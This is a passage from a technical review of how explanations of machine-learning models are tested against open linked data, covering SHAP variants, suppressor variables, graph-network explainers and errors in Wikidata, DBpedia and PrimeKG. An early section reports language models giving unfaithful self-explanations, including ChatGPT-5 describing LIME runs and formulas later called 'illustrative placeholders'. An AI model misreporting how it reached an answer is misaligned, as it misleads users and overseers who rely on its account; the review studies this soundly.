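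The datasets record which pairs match but not why, so Teofili and colleagues tested the models' reasons on the models. Making the changes that the models proposed to whole fields reversed the answer in 63–81% of cases, compared with 82–100% for established post hoc explainers. One of these, CERTA, was expected to score 100% because it keeps changing a record until the answer reverses. Deleting the highest-ranked fields or words also reduced the models' accuracy more when the ranking came from a post hoc explainer than when it came from the model. The models' own rankings often changed with the prompt, even for the same pair of records.

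Another test measured how well the two kinds of explanation agreed. Suppose a language model gives the model number a score of 0.8 and the sensor a score of 0.2. If its counterfactual changes only the model number, the agreement is 0.8, and if it changes only the sensor, the agreement is 0.2. Llama's average agreement on whole fields was between 0.06 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. Of the other two models, one averaged 0.72–0.78 and the other 0.28–0.43, but the article's chart and text differ on which was which. On individual words, no average exceeded 0.25.

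Low agreement between a model's scores and its counterfactuals is a warning sign, but high agreement is only weak evidence that either is accurate. When Teofili and colleagues asked Claude how it had made its counterfactuals, its answers described changing the highest-scoring field first. If that is accurate, the counterfactuals would agree with the scores even if the scores were invented. ChatGPT-5's answers usually described running LIME, a well-known explainer that needs many predictions, and gave its formulas. Some then described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

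### Reasons the model has already read

A graph neural network learns only from the graph it was trained on, whereas a language model's training data probably includes Wikipedia, the public drug databases and many articles that explain the facts in them. The model could rely on how often the names "benazepril" and "high blood pressure" appear together to answer that the drug treats the condition, and then add the textbook sentence about ACE. The explanation would match DrugMechDB even if the model had not used the mechanism to reach its answer.

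Hiding the names doesn't always help. When Mohan and Karaletsos replaced a disease's name with its description from a disease ontology, GPT-4o recognised the disease anyway.

For a few open models, a tester can search the training data for the text of an explanation. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches the full training data of the OLMo models, trillions of words and word fragments, for exact matches with a model's output. A match shows that the model could have copied its reason, but not that it did, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the same reason.

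Teofili and colleagues had another language model write new records about fictional books and car parts. The three models they tested had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.85 on these records, but all scored a perfect 1 on a well-known set of restaurant listings. They may have done better on the restaurants because they remembered them, but the fictional records may also be harder. Some of the book records, for instance, are in other languages.

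### Breaking a link in a drug's mechanism

A tester can also change one real fact and keep the rest. If an answer depends on a mechanism, breaking the mechanism should change the answer. Mohan and Karaletsos built a dataset of 6,000 such changes from DrugMechDB. Each prompt describes patients in whom one link behaves abnormally, and some ask whether the drug would still work. The possible answers are that the treatment is unaffected, partly blocked, fully blocked, or harmful.

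They tested five models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the two best, on links that the mechanism needs. A "later link" starts further along the chain than the drug.

| Change | Mechanism included in the prompt | Mechanism left out |
|---|---|---|
| Drug's own link deleted | 0.999 | 0.955 |
| Later link deleted | 0.930 | 0.230 |
| Drug's own link reversed | 0.993 | 0.706 |
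| Later link reversed | 0.888 | 0.306 |

When given the mechanism, o4-mini nearly always traced the effects of the change. Without it, the model did badly on later links, though the low scores are partly due to the reference answers. The most common answer in these cases was "partly blocked", and accepting it would raise the scores from 0.230 to 0.829 and from 0.306 to 0.781. In at least one case that answer was right, because the drug also affects the disease through routes that DrugMechDB doesn't record.

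Some of the written reasons suggest that the model recalled known facts rather than following the prompt. The antibiotic ceftriaxone normally reduces the activity of a bacterial protein. When a prompt said that it increased the activity, o4-mini reasoned that patients might need a higher dose to get the same inhibition, which assumes that the drug still reduces the activity.

The dataset includes controls in which the abnormal link leads to a random protein, so the drug should work as usual. These controls help detect models that answer "blocked" whenever a prompt mentions a fault. Other prompts add a link that should let a drug treat a new disease. When these prompts left out the mechanisms, o4-mini proposed a mechanism in 96–97% of cases. Those answers counted as correct, but more than a quarter of the proposed mechanisms shared no intermediate step with the expected one. When the prompts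 included the mechanisms, every proposed mechanism shared at least one intermediate step with the expected one.

These tests change links in DrugMechDB's account of the drug, which may differ from the model's. A more direct test of a stated reason would be to ask the model for the mechanism first, then compare the effects of breaking a link it named and one it didn't. If the answer changed equally often in both cases, the stated mechanism would be a poor guide to what the answer depended on. Even if the effects clearly differed, the model might not have used the mechanism for its original answer. It could have recalled that benazepril treats high blood pressure in ordinary patients, and worked through the mechanism only when a prompt described unusual ones.

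## Does a match with the data show what the model relied on?

A match with the data does not by itself show what the model relied on. An explanation can match for reasons unrelated to how the model made its prediction, and it can fail to match because it correctly describes a model that relied on something else. How much a match reveals depends mainly on how likely the model was to rely on the recorded relationship, and how likely the explainer was to output that relationship even if the model did not rely on it.

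### The four cases

Suppose a knowledge graph records that a drug treats a disease by acting on a certain protein. A model predicts that the drug treats the disease, and an explainer gives one fact as the reason. The model may have relied on the protein or on something else, such as the drug's similarity to other drugs. A faithful explainer identifies whatever the model relied on, whereas an unfaithful one gives an answer that doesn't depend on it, though that answer may happen to be right.

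| | Faithful explainer | Unfaithful explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Model relied on the recorded relationship | match | match or mismatch |
| Model relied on something else | mismatch | match or mismatch |

If an explanation matches the data, that rules out only one of the four cases, in which the explainer is faithful but the model relied on something other than the recorded relationship. A mismatch rules out only the case in which the explainer is faithful and the model did rely on that relationship.

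Either result can still shift the odds. Let *L* be the probability that the model relied on the recorded relationship, and *m* the probability that an unfaithful explainer would name it anyway. If the explainer's faithfulness is independent of what the model learned, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{match: odds of faithfulness} \times \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{mismatch: odds of faithfulness} \times \frac{1-L}{1-m}$$

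Suppose *L* is 0.5 and an unfaithful explainer would pick at random from 20 facts, so *m* is 0.05. A match then multiplies the odds that the explainer is faithful by 10. But if an unfaithful explainer would favour textbook mechanisms, *m* might be 0.9. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.56, so the tester should trust the explainer slightly less than before. A mismatch would multiply the odds by 5, because an unfaithful explainer would nearly always have given the textbook answer.

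Some of the earlier tests have a very high *m*. For the program that reverses a marriage triple without using the network, *m* is 1.

A match also makes it more likely that the model relied on the recorded relationship, as long as the explainer has some chance of being faithful. If that chance is 50% and *m* is 0.9, a match roughly doubles the odds.

### Two models with nearly the same predictions

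*L* is hard to estimate from a model's accuracy, because models can make nearly the same predictions from different features. For example, two hypothetical models predict house prices from illness ($x_1$) and deprivation ($x_2$). Both inputs are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

$$f_A = -2x_1, \qquad f_B = -x_1 - x_2$$

Model A's predictions have a variance of 4, and model B's have a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Their covariance is 2 × (1 + 0.9) = 3.8, so their correlation is 3.8/√(4 × 3.8), or about 0.97. Given the usual noise in house prices, a tester might struggle to tell which model was more accurate.

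However, the models would respond differently to some changes. If new benefit rules lowered the recorded illness figure by one unit everywhere, without changing anyone's circumstances, A's predictions would rise by 2 and B's by 1.

A district at (1, 1) is one standard deviation above the mean on both features, and both models predict −2 for it. For linear models, interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight times its distance from the mean. The result is (−2, 0) for A and (−1, −1) for B, and each is correct for its own model. But if the reference lists both illness and deprivation as reasons for low prices, only B's explanation passes.

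Conditional SHAP gives a different answer for A. With deprivation fixed at 1, it averages A's predictions over districts that have that level of deprivation. If the features are jointly normal, the average illness in those districts is 0.9, so the expected prediction is −1.8. The four values that the calculation needs are

$$v(\varnothing)=0, \quad v(\text{illness})=-2, \quad v(\text{deprivation})=-1.8, \quad v(\text{both})=-2$$

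Illness contributes −2 if it comes first and −2 − (−1.8) = −0.2 if it comes second, which averages −1.1. Deprivation contributes −1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages −0.9. So deprivation gets almost half the credit, even though A doesn't use it. For B, the two features are interchangeable at this point, so each gets −1.

| | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
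|---|---|---|
| Model A | (−2, 0) | (−1.1, −0.9) |
| Model B | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The conditional values are nearly the same for both models. They would match a reference that lists both features, whichever model the tester was explaining.

### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Researchers have long disagreed about which version of SHAP to use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose, because interventional values are true to the model and conditional values, which they call observational, are true to the data.

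Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for interventional SHAP values with a bank that turns down a loan applicant. The applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from a lending site to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. As they more or less acknowledge, this result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value. The experiment still illustrates their argument that a conditional explanation may lead applicants to change something the model ignores.

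Critics object that interventional values depend on inputs that hardly ever occur. To compute the contribution of illness in the district above, the method combines an illness score of 1 with deprivation scores from all districts. About 16% of those scores are −1 or lower, which puts illness at least 2 units above deprivation. Fewer than one real district in 100,000 would have such a gap. This is harmless for a linear model, which follows the same formula everywhere. A more flexible model may give erratic predictions for combinations absent from its training data, and those predictions would affect the attribution.

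Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for conditional SHAP with a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. A biologist cares about the genes and uses the model only to find them. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up the measurements of those 40 and some noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP.

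This experiment compares explanations with the data, and conditional SHAP scored higher because it also credited genes that the lasso regression had left out. A tester who took the score as a measure of faithfulness would prefer the explainer that described the model less accurately. Chen and colleagues don't make this mistake, since they were trying to find the genes. They also recovered more genes by keeping interventional SHAP and switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

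Crediting an unused feature can be useful. In a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, conditional SHAP also credited body mass index, which wasn't an input. The method could similarly reveal that a lender's model depends on proxies for a characteristic the lender deliberately left out.

Both sides seem right about their own examples, because interventional SHAP measures how the prediction responds to an input, while conditional SHAP measures how much the expected prediction changes once a feature's value is known. The interventional version is better for testing faithfulness, but its results need some caution because it can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs.

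A third version, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), depends on which feature causes which. If deprivation causes illness, raising deprivation to 1 raises expected illness to 0.9, and model A's values are (−1.1, −0.9). If illness causes deprivation, or another factor causes both, the values are (−2, 0). A table of official statistics doesn't record the direction of causation, so the tester would have to assume it.

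The terminology can also mislead anyone who looks up the earlier work. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the choice as between the model and the data, but it lists several papers under the opposite heading from the one Chen and colleagues used.

### Features that help without being related to the outcome

In the gene experiment, the reference at least consisted of features that helped predict the outcome. But an accurate model sometimes also needs a feature that has no relationship with the outcome.

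In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, regardless of what they ate.

Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes is about 99%. After 100 grams, the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%. An accurate model must therefore use the size of breakfast, and a faithful explainer will report that a large breakfast counted against diabetes. No sensible medical knowledge graph would record that large breakfasts prevent diabetes, so this explanation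 would fail a comparison with the data.

A suppressor variable is a feature that improves predictions by accounting for noise in another feature. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. The disease is equally common in both, but a model can diagnose it better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

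Conditional SHAP doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a marker is the sum of a disease signal and a baseline, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the model subtracts the baseline to recover the signal. One patient's marker is 3 units above average, 2 of them from a high baseline. Interventional SHAP gives 3 to the marker and −2 to the baseline, while conditional SHAP gives 1.25 and −0.25. The baseline's value is smaller under conditional SHAP but still not zero, even though the baseline is unrelated to the disease, so it is slightly misleading to call the method "true to the data".

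Wilming and colleagues also tested explainers on two classes of artificial 8 × 8-pixel images. The class affected some pixels on the left of the image, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected pixels in the upper left and upper right. At the highest signal strength, linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. They measured how well each explainer ranked the class-related pixels above the others. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at an area under the ROC curve of around 0.6, little better than guessing, and SHAP did moderately well. A few methods scored almost perfectly, including one based on the covariance between each pixel and the model's output.

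These scores do not rank the methods by faithfulness to the model. The upper right corner contained no information about the class, but it helped the classifiers cancel the distractor in the upper left. The covariance method scored well partly because it left that corner out. Wilming and colleagues state that they count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. They argue that people who see a feature marked as important will assume such a relationship. This concern is reasonable, but leaving the corner out gives people a less accurate account of the model.

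The disagreement extends to tests of faithfulness. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what about a dozen methods return for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP credit the suppressor. So do two common checks that remove or scramble a feature and measure how much worse the predictions become. Wilming and colleagues consider this a weakness of the checks, but it seems correct for measuring faithfulness, since the predictions do get worse without the suppressor.

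*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies the same standard, counting credit given to suppressors as a false positive. Martin and Haufe avoid these false positives with a causal diagram of how breakfast and diabetes affect glucose, and their method gives breakfast no credit. That is the right answer for someone studying diabetes, but it hides from someone checking the model an input that can move the predicted risk from under 0.1% to 99%.

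### A direction the network cannot represent

The house-price and glucose models could have learned the recorded relationship, and the question was whether they had. The network in the Royalty tests, however, could not have learned the whole grandparent rule from any training data.

The reason is its scoring formula, which Halliwell explains comes from an earlier link-prediction model called DistMult. The formula multiplies the vectors entry by entry, so a triple and its reverse always get the same score.

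For example, suppose Princess Marie Anne's vector is (2, 1), Anne of Austria's is (3, −1), and the vector for "has grandparent" is (1, 2). The score for "Marie Anne has grandparent Anne" is 2 × 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 × (−1) = 4. The score for "Anne has grandparent Marie Anne" is 3 × 1 × 2 + (−1) × 2 × 1, which is also 4.

This symmetry suits marriage, but a grandparent rule depends on direction. The people's vectors might contain information about each person's generation, but the score can't use it to distinguish the older person from the younger. At best, the network can learn that one of the two is the other's grandparent.

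Suppose GNNExplainer returned exactly the two parent facts in the rule, a perfect match. Whatever links GNNExplainer masks, the false, reversed triple has the same score as the true one. GNNExplainer would therefore solve the same optimisation problem for both, and it could return the same two facts to explain the false claim that Marie Anne is Anne's grandmother. The match might show that the network used those two links, but it couldn't show that the network applied the rule.

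Accuracy may not reveal the problem. If the false triples in the test pair people at random, the network can reject most of them without distinguishing the older person from the younger. Halliwell asks whether a bad explanation comes from the explainer or from an embedding that captures too little of the graph. For grandparents, the symmetric scoring function is at least part of the cause. The explainers could still be at fault, because they also did poorly on marriages, where symmetry is correct.

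Other mismatches between a reference and a graph neural network are harder to see from the formula. Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, examine how comparing explanations with a reference can mislead, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems they found. Suppose a network sorts graphs into two classes, one containing pattern A and the other pattern B. The network can answer "A" by default and switch to "B" only when it finds pattern B. It then never uses pattern A, so failing to highlight A is not an error in the explanation.

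A weak network may not have learned the pattern at all, and some designs force a network to process parts of the graph outside the reference. A match can also be misleading. If the expected answer is a node's nearest neighbours, an explainer can score well by always returning the nearest neighbours, which is another case of a high *m*.

Khan and Mobaraki (2023) include redundant evidence in a similar list of difficulties. A common test pattern is a "house", a triangle on top of a square. If nothing else in the graph contains a triangle, a network can recognise houses from their roofs, and an explainer that correctly returns the roof will miss the rest of the house, which is also part of the reference. Faber and colleagues still saw a use for known answers, and built three artificial datasets intended to avoid these problems.

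### Accurate models with different attributions

The difference between models A and B would matter little if real models of similar accuracy usually relied on the same features. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested this on 24 datasets from areas including medicine, lending and criminal justice. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, using three random seeds, and compared them only on cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. There were 9,351 such cases, each with ten pairs of models to compare, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

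For each pair, Thackshanaramana calculated how similarly the two models' SHAP values ranked the features. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Even among the three highest-ranked features, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one.

For 200 people in an income dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same predictions, but SHAP typically ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest for XGBoost, and education, sex and age highest for logistic regression. A labour economist's list of reasons for high income would surely include education. Judged by that list, SHAP would look like a better explainer for the logistic regression, although only the model had changed.

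The exact figures need some caution. The models gave the same yes-or-no answers, but perhaps with different probabilities, and their average accuracies ranged from 0.792 to 0.827. Thackshanaramana also used one SHAP procedure for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap between them. With LIME, which works the same way on every model, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 on five of the datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of simple linear approximations.

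Another experiment compared pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds, to rule out training noise. Their rank correlation was exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. This weakens the claim that the type of model causes nearly all the disagreement. The broader finding doesn't depend on that claim, because even the different tree-based models often disagreed.

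Changing the explainer but not the model can have a similar effect. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reference with a single ranking can't match all of these explanations, and the one it matches best may not be the most faithful to the model.

### When a match is good evidence

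A match can still show what the model relied on. If a model is highly accurate and there is only one way to reach the right answer, the model must have used it. The reference data then describe how the model decides as well as facts about the world, and an explainer that fails to identify this method is probably wrong.

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) relies on this reasoning. It compares each explanation with a concept that an accurate network should have learned, and separately measures whether the explanation preserves the network's prediction.

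The house-price models show why both conditions matter. Suppose prices follow model B exactly, but illness and deprivation are independent. Model A's predictions would then correlate with actual prices at only 0.71, and a tester would notice. When features are independent, the mean squared error of linear models like these is the sum of the squared errors in their weights. If such a model accounts for 99% of the variation in prices, neither weight can be off by more than about 0.14. The two versions of SHAP also agree in this case, so the tester doesn't have to choose between them.

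With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, a model could account for 99% of the variation with weights of −1.44 and −0.56 in place of −1 and −1. High accuracy is therefore compatible with a wide range of explanations when the features are not independent.

The two conditions together make *L* high in the earlier formula. If *L* is 0.95 and an unfaithful explainer would pick at random from 20 facts, a match multiplies the odds that the explainer is faithful by 19, and a mismatch divides them by 19.

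There is also some direct evidence that the two kinds of test can agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations against known patterns in three datasets, and against the model by checking whether the explanation was enough to produce the prediction and whether removing it changed the prediction. The two sets of scores were highly correlated. The paper uses this to justify model-based scores where no reference exists, but the result equally supports using a reference on those three datasets. However, two of the datasets were artificial graphs with planted patterns, where the model may have had few other ways to reach the right prediction.

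Real linked data usually offer a model several ways to reach the right answer. A family graph may contain the reversed triple or a brother's grandparents, and a drug graph may contain similar drugs that already treat the disease. High accuracy doesn't show which of these the model used if the test set allows the same shortcuts as the training set. *BAGEL* (2022) points out that it isn't always clear that the model used the supposed ground truth. Even planting the answer in artificial data may not settle what the model relied on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise several earlier artificial datasets for defining the correct explanation without reference to the model, which may have learned something else.

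The reference must also list what an accurate model needs, which may differ from what is related to the outcome. In the diabetes example, even the best possible model uses carbohydrate intake at breakfast, so a fair reference would include it alongside glucose. A curated medical source would have no reason to list it, so the tester would have to work out that it belongs there from how the glucose readings came about.

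## Where is open linked data incomplete, wrong or ambiguous as a reference?

Open linked data omits some true facts and includes some false ones, so a test that relies on it can lower an explainer's score for using a true fact or raise it for using a false one. Both problems occur often enough to affect a test, though their rates differ greatly between datasets and even between relations in the same dataset.

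### Missing facts

A triple missing from a knowledge graph is false under the closed-world assumption but unknown under the open-world assumption. According to *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022), most real graphs follow the open-world assumption because they are incomplete and rarely include triples known to be false. But the usual scores count every unlisted fact as a mistake.

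Suppose four facts, A, B, C and D, support a prediction, but the reference lists only A and B. One explainer returns A, C and D, and another returns A and an irrelevant fact.

| Explanation | Measured precision | Measured recall | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and D | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A and an irrelevant fact | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The first explainer made no mistakes and found three times as many supporting facts, but the second gets the better score.

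Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, found a real case in which missing facts lowered a link-prediction model's score. They asked the model which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test answers were swimming and sailing, and the model ranked four other sports above them, which gave it a mean reciprocal rank of 0.20. All four had been in the Games. When they added these four and two other missing sports to the answers, the score rose to 0.82.

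They also derived an approximation for the expected score. If a question has *N* correct answers, each answer is missing from the reference with probability *β*, and the model recognises a share *ℓ* of the correct answers, then

$$E[\text{MRR}] \approx \frac{\ln\bigl(\ell\,\beta\,(N+2)\bigr) + 0.577}{\beta\,(N+1)}$$

If there are 20 correct answers and half are missing from the data, a perfect model scores only about 0.28, because it ranks some unlisted correct answers above listed ones. A model that recognises half the answers scores 0.22. Random variation can easily exceed a difference this small, so the better model may score lower. The same problem would affect an explainer that ranks facts.

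Open linked data is much less complete for some relations than for others. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) compared 76 facts from a language model with Wikidata. Wikidata confirmed 11 of the 12 birth years, but none of the nine statements about who had influenced whom.

One remedy is to report precision as a range. In the example above, the first explainer's precision is between 1/3 (if both unlisted facts are irrelevant) and 1. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give such ranges for facts that language models extracted from documents, in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* For Claude Sonnet 5, they could not check 12.6% of the facts because the reference had no match for one of their entities. The model's precision was 0.461 if all of these facts were wrong and 0.588 if all were right. Even this range is probably too narrow, since a true fact about two matched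 entities still counts as wrong if the reference omits it.

Curators can also state that a particular list is complete, such as the sports at one Olympics. A tester can then treat anything absent from that list as false. Each statement covers only a small part of a graph, and someone has to verify it. Recoin, a tool that Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) describe in *SQuIREL*, takes less work but gives a weaker indication of completeness. It finds properties that a Wikidata entry lacks but similar entries usually have. It can't detect that an entry lists only two of someone's three children, or a gap that all the similar entries share.

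Completing the reference doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to the model. d'Amato (2025) notes in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs* that most link predictors learn from "false" triples made by randomly replacing an entity in a true one, and that some of these triples are true facts missing from the graph. A model may therefore have learned to reject fact C. A faithful explainer would then be right to leave C out, however well it supports the prediction in reality.

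Some explainers are designed to find missing facts. d'Amato describes one, IMAGINE, that explains a prediction with new triples. Its precision would be zero against a reference taken from the same graph. But its triples do need checking, because its candidates for explaining why Milan is located in Italy include both "Milan is a city in Italy" and "Milan is a city in France".

### Wrong facts

DBpedia's ontology states what type of subject and object many relations should have, so software can look for triples that break these rules. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) checked about 600,000 triples this way and found that 15–18% broke a rule, depending on the set of topics. One such triple gives a medieval scholar's occupation as "Baghdad".

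Many of the rules are wrong too. The relation "academic discipline" expects a journal as its subject, so "Albert Einstein has the academic discipline physics" breaks the rule. When Andrade and colleagues checked 1,243 triples about well-known topics by hand, they found that 123 of the 262 rejected triples were fine. Overall, they judged 19% of the triples invalid or doubtful, compared with 5% of 208 triples about random topics. They deliberately accepted factual inaccuracies if a triple made sense, so a plausible but false birthplace would have passed. The rate of factual errors could therefore be higher.

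DBpedia inherits errors from Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for Wikidata. It used obscure Wikidata facts as quiz questions for language models and checked the answers against Wikipedia and primary sources.

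| Relation | Share that passed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | none |
| Founding year | about 95% | wrong date field extracted |
| Founder | 75% | an organisation in place of a person |
| Sculptor | about 70% | the foundry that cast the bronze |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the original story |
| Headquarters | 25% | the company has moved |

The rates are rough because they rest on only about 120 manual checks in total, and some failures came from ambiguous questions or faulty extraction. Still, they suggest that a single error rate for all of Wikidata would be little use to a tester.

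*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) compared PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph, with prescriptions in 183,950 hospital admissions. On average, patients with a condition had about three times the odds of receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as a treatment for it. But doctors did not generally avoid drugs that PrimeKG lists as unsafe for a condition. Prescribing consistently supported 649 of these warnings and consistently contradicted 1,817. Some of the contradicted warnings are clear errors. For example, PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as unsafe for a clotting disorder that heparin can cause, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that disorder.

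Other suspicious triples may be correct. A heart drug that can harm weak kidneys might still be prescribed often to patients with weak kidneys, because many of them also have heart disease. The prescriptions are useful for finding suspicious triples, but a clinician still has to examine those triples.

If a fact in the reference is wrong, explainers score better for repeating it and worse for omitting it. The problem grows with the length of the explanation. If each triple has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a path of four triples has only an 81% chance of being entirely right.

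The usual remedy is for experts to audit a sample of the relations that the test uses. The sample has to be fairly large to estimate the error rate precisely. Andrade and colleagues found 11 bad triples in 208, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%.

Lin and colleagues simulated error correction on two graphs that language models had extracted from documents. Reviewing entities in order of their chance of error times their number of facts left 3–4 percentage points more of the errors in place than reviewing facts one by one. Correcting one entity could repair every fact it appears in, but many of the facts also had a wrong relation, so correcting the entity alone did not repair them.

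An audit can make the reference more accurate, but the model may have learned from the uncorrected version. In the PrimeKG study, a language model followed the contradicted warnings about as readily as the supported ones. If an explainer reports that a model relied on the false warning about fondaparinux, the report could be correct. The tester should therefore also keep the uncorrected graph and check whether surprising explanations appear in it.

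### False links and ambiguous names

Linked datasets often use different identifiers for the same thing, and software treats two identifiers as one when a "same as" triple links them. If the triple is false, the software mixes up the facts about two different things.

Suppose someone links Putnam, a town in Connecticut, to Putnam County in Florida as the same place. Software that applies the link will infer that the town is in Florida and that the county is in Connecticut. It will also assign each place the other's population, illness rate and house prices. A tester who looks up the town's illness rate may get the county's, and then mark a correct explanation as wrong.

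One false identity link can also imply many others, because identity works in both directions and carries over from one link to the next. If ten datasets have correctly linked identifiers for the town and ten others have them for the county, a single false link between the two groups creates 10 × 10 = 100 false pairs.

Automatic linking picks the wrong entity fairly often. In one of Lin and colleagues' graphs, GPT-4.1-mini linked entities to Wikipedia with 83.4% accuracy. If errors at the two ends of a triple were independent, both ends would be right in only about 70% of triples (0.834²). In *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, only 36 of 76 facts matched Wikidata at first, but 24 of the 40 mismatches came from looking up the wrong entity. Once those lookups were corrected and the facts that Wikidata couldn't settle were excluded, 60 of 62 facts were right.

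Contradictions expose some false links. For example, a rule that a town can't be in two states would flag Putnam. Matching on more than the name also helps. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* added a year, country or other detail to its questions after finding that "Madonna and Child" could refer to dozens of paintings. But two people with the same name, profession and country could still be confused with each other.

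In other cases the entity is clear but the question has more than one defensible answer. Wikidata places Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, and a reference that lists only one will penalise an explanation that gives another. A tester can accept any of the three, much as the French royal-family benchmark accepts several explanations for one fact. The question about the island is probably better left out, because checking cannot settle whose territory it is.

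### Uneven coverage

Wikidata's gaps are spread unevenly, which makes them harder to allow for. Nwachukwu and colleagues measured how detailed its entries are, using six features such as references, links from other entries and added details like dates, and grouped similar entries. The least detailed group contained 48% of 852 Brazilian oil paintings and none of 901 French ones. It also contained 80% of male and 66% of female Nigerian writers, compared with about a third of British writers of either sex.

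The number of entries is also uneven across countries. The study covered 1,822 Nigerian writers and 12,645 British ones, although Nigeria's population is about three times Britain's.

Suppose an explainer returns ten true supporting facts for every writer, and the reference includes eight of them for a British writer but only three for a Nigerian one. The explainer's measured precision is 0.8 for British writers and 0.3 for Nigerian ones, even though it works equally well for both. The average over all the writers is 0.74, which hides this difference and would also hide it if the explainer really did work badly for Nigerian writers.

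Coverage of other groups has similar gaps. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on what Wikidata lacks. In one of the studies it cites, Western artists had about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western ones.

Coverage of diseases depends on what scientists have studied and curators have recorded. The XAIPath comparison began with 464 usable drug mechanisms, all short and well established, so we can learn little from its results about diseases whose mechanisms are still unclear. Those are often the diseases for which people most want a new drug.

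Reporting scores separately for each group shows the skew, and auditing a few entries in each group gives some idea of how much of it comes from the reference. Adding a national library or museum catalogue as a second reference may fill some gaps. But Ripoll and colleagues point out that some gaps come from the available sources rather than from Wikidata's editors. If little has been published about a writer, a second dataset probably won't help. People and places with no entry are missing from the test.

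### Area averages

Official statistics usually describe areas rather than the people who live there. Inferring a relationship between households from a relationship between areas is called the ecological fallacy.

Take three imaginary zones with 100 households each. Some households include someone with a long-term illness.

| Zone | Households with illness | Average home value, with illness | Average home value, without illness | Average home value, all |
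|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | £304,000 | £244,000 | £250,000 |
| B | 30 | £242,000 | £182,000 | £200,000 |
| C | 50 | £180,000 | £120,000 | £150,000 |

Zones with more illness have cheaper homes. But within every zone, households with illness have homes worth £60,000 more than those without, perhaps because their members tend to be older people who bought large houses long ago. Even across all 300 households, the homes of those with illness are worth about £21,000 more on average.

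Open data would typically include only the second and last columns. A tester who used them to check explanations for a model of individual homes would expect illness to have a negative attribution, and would fail an explainer that correctly reported a positive one.

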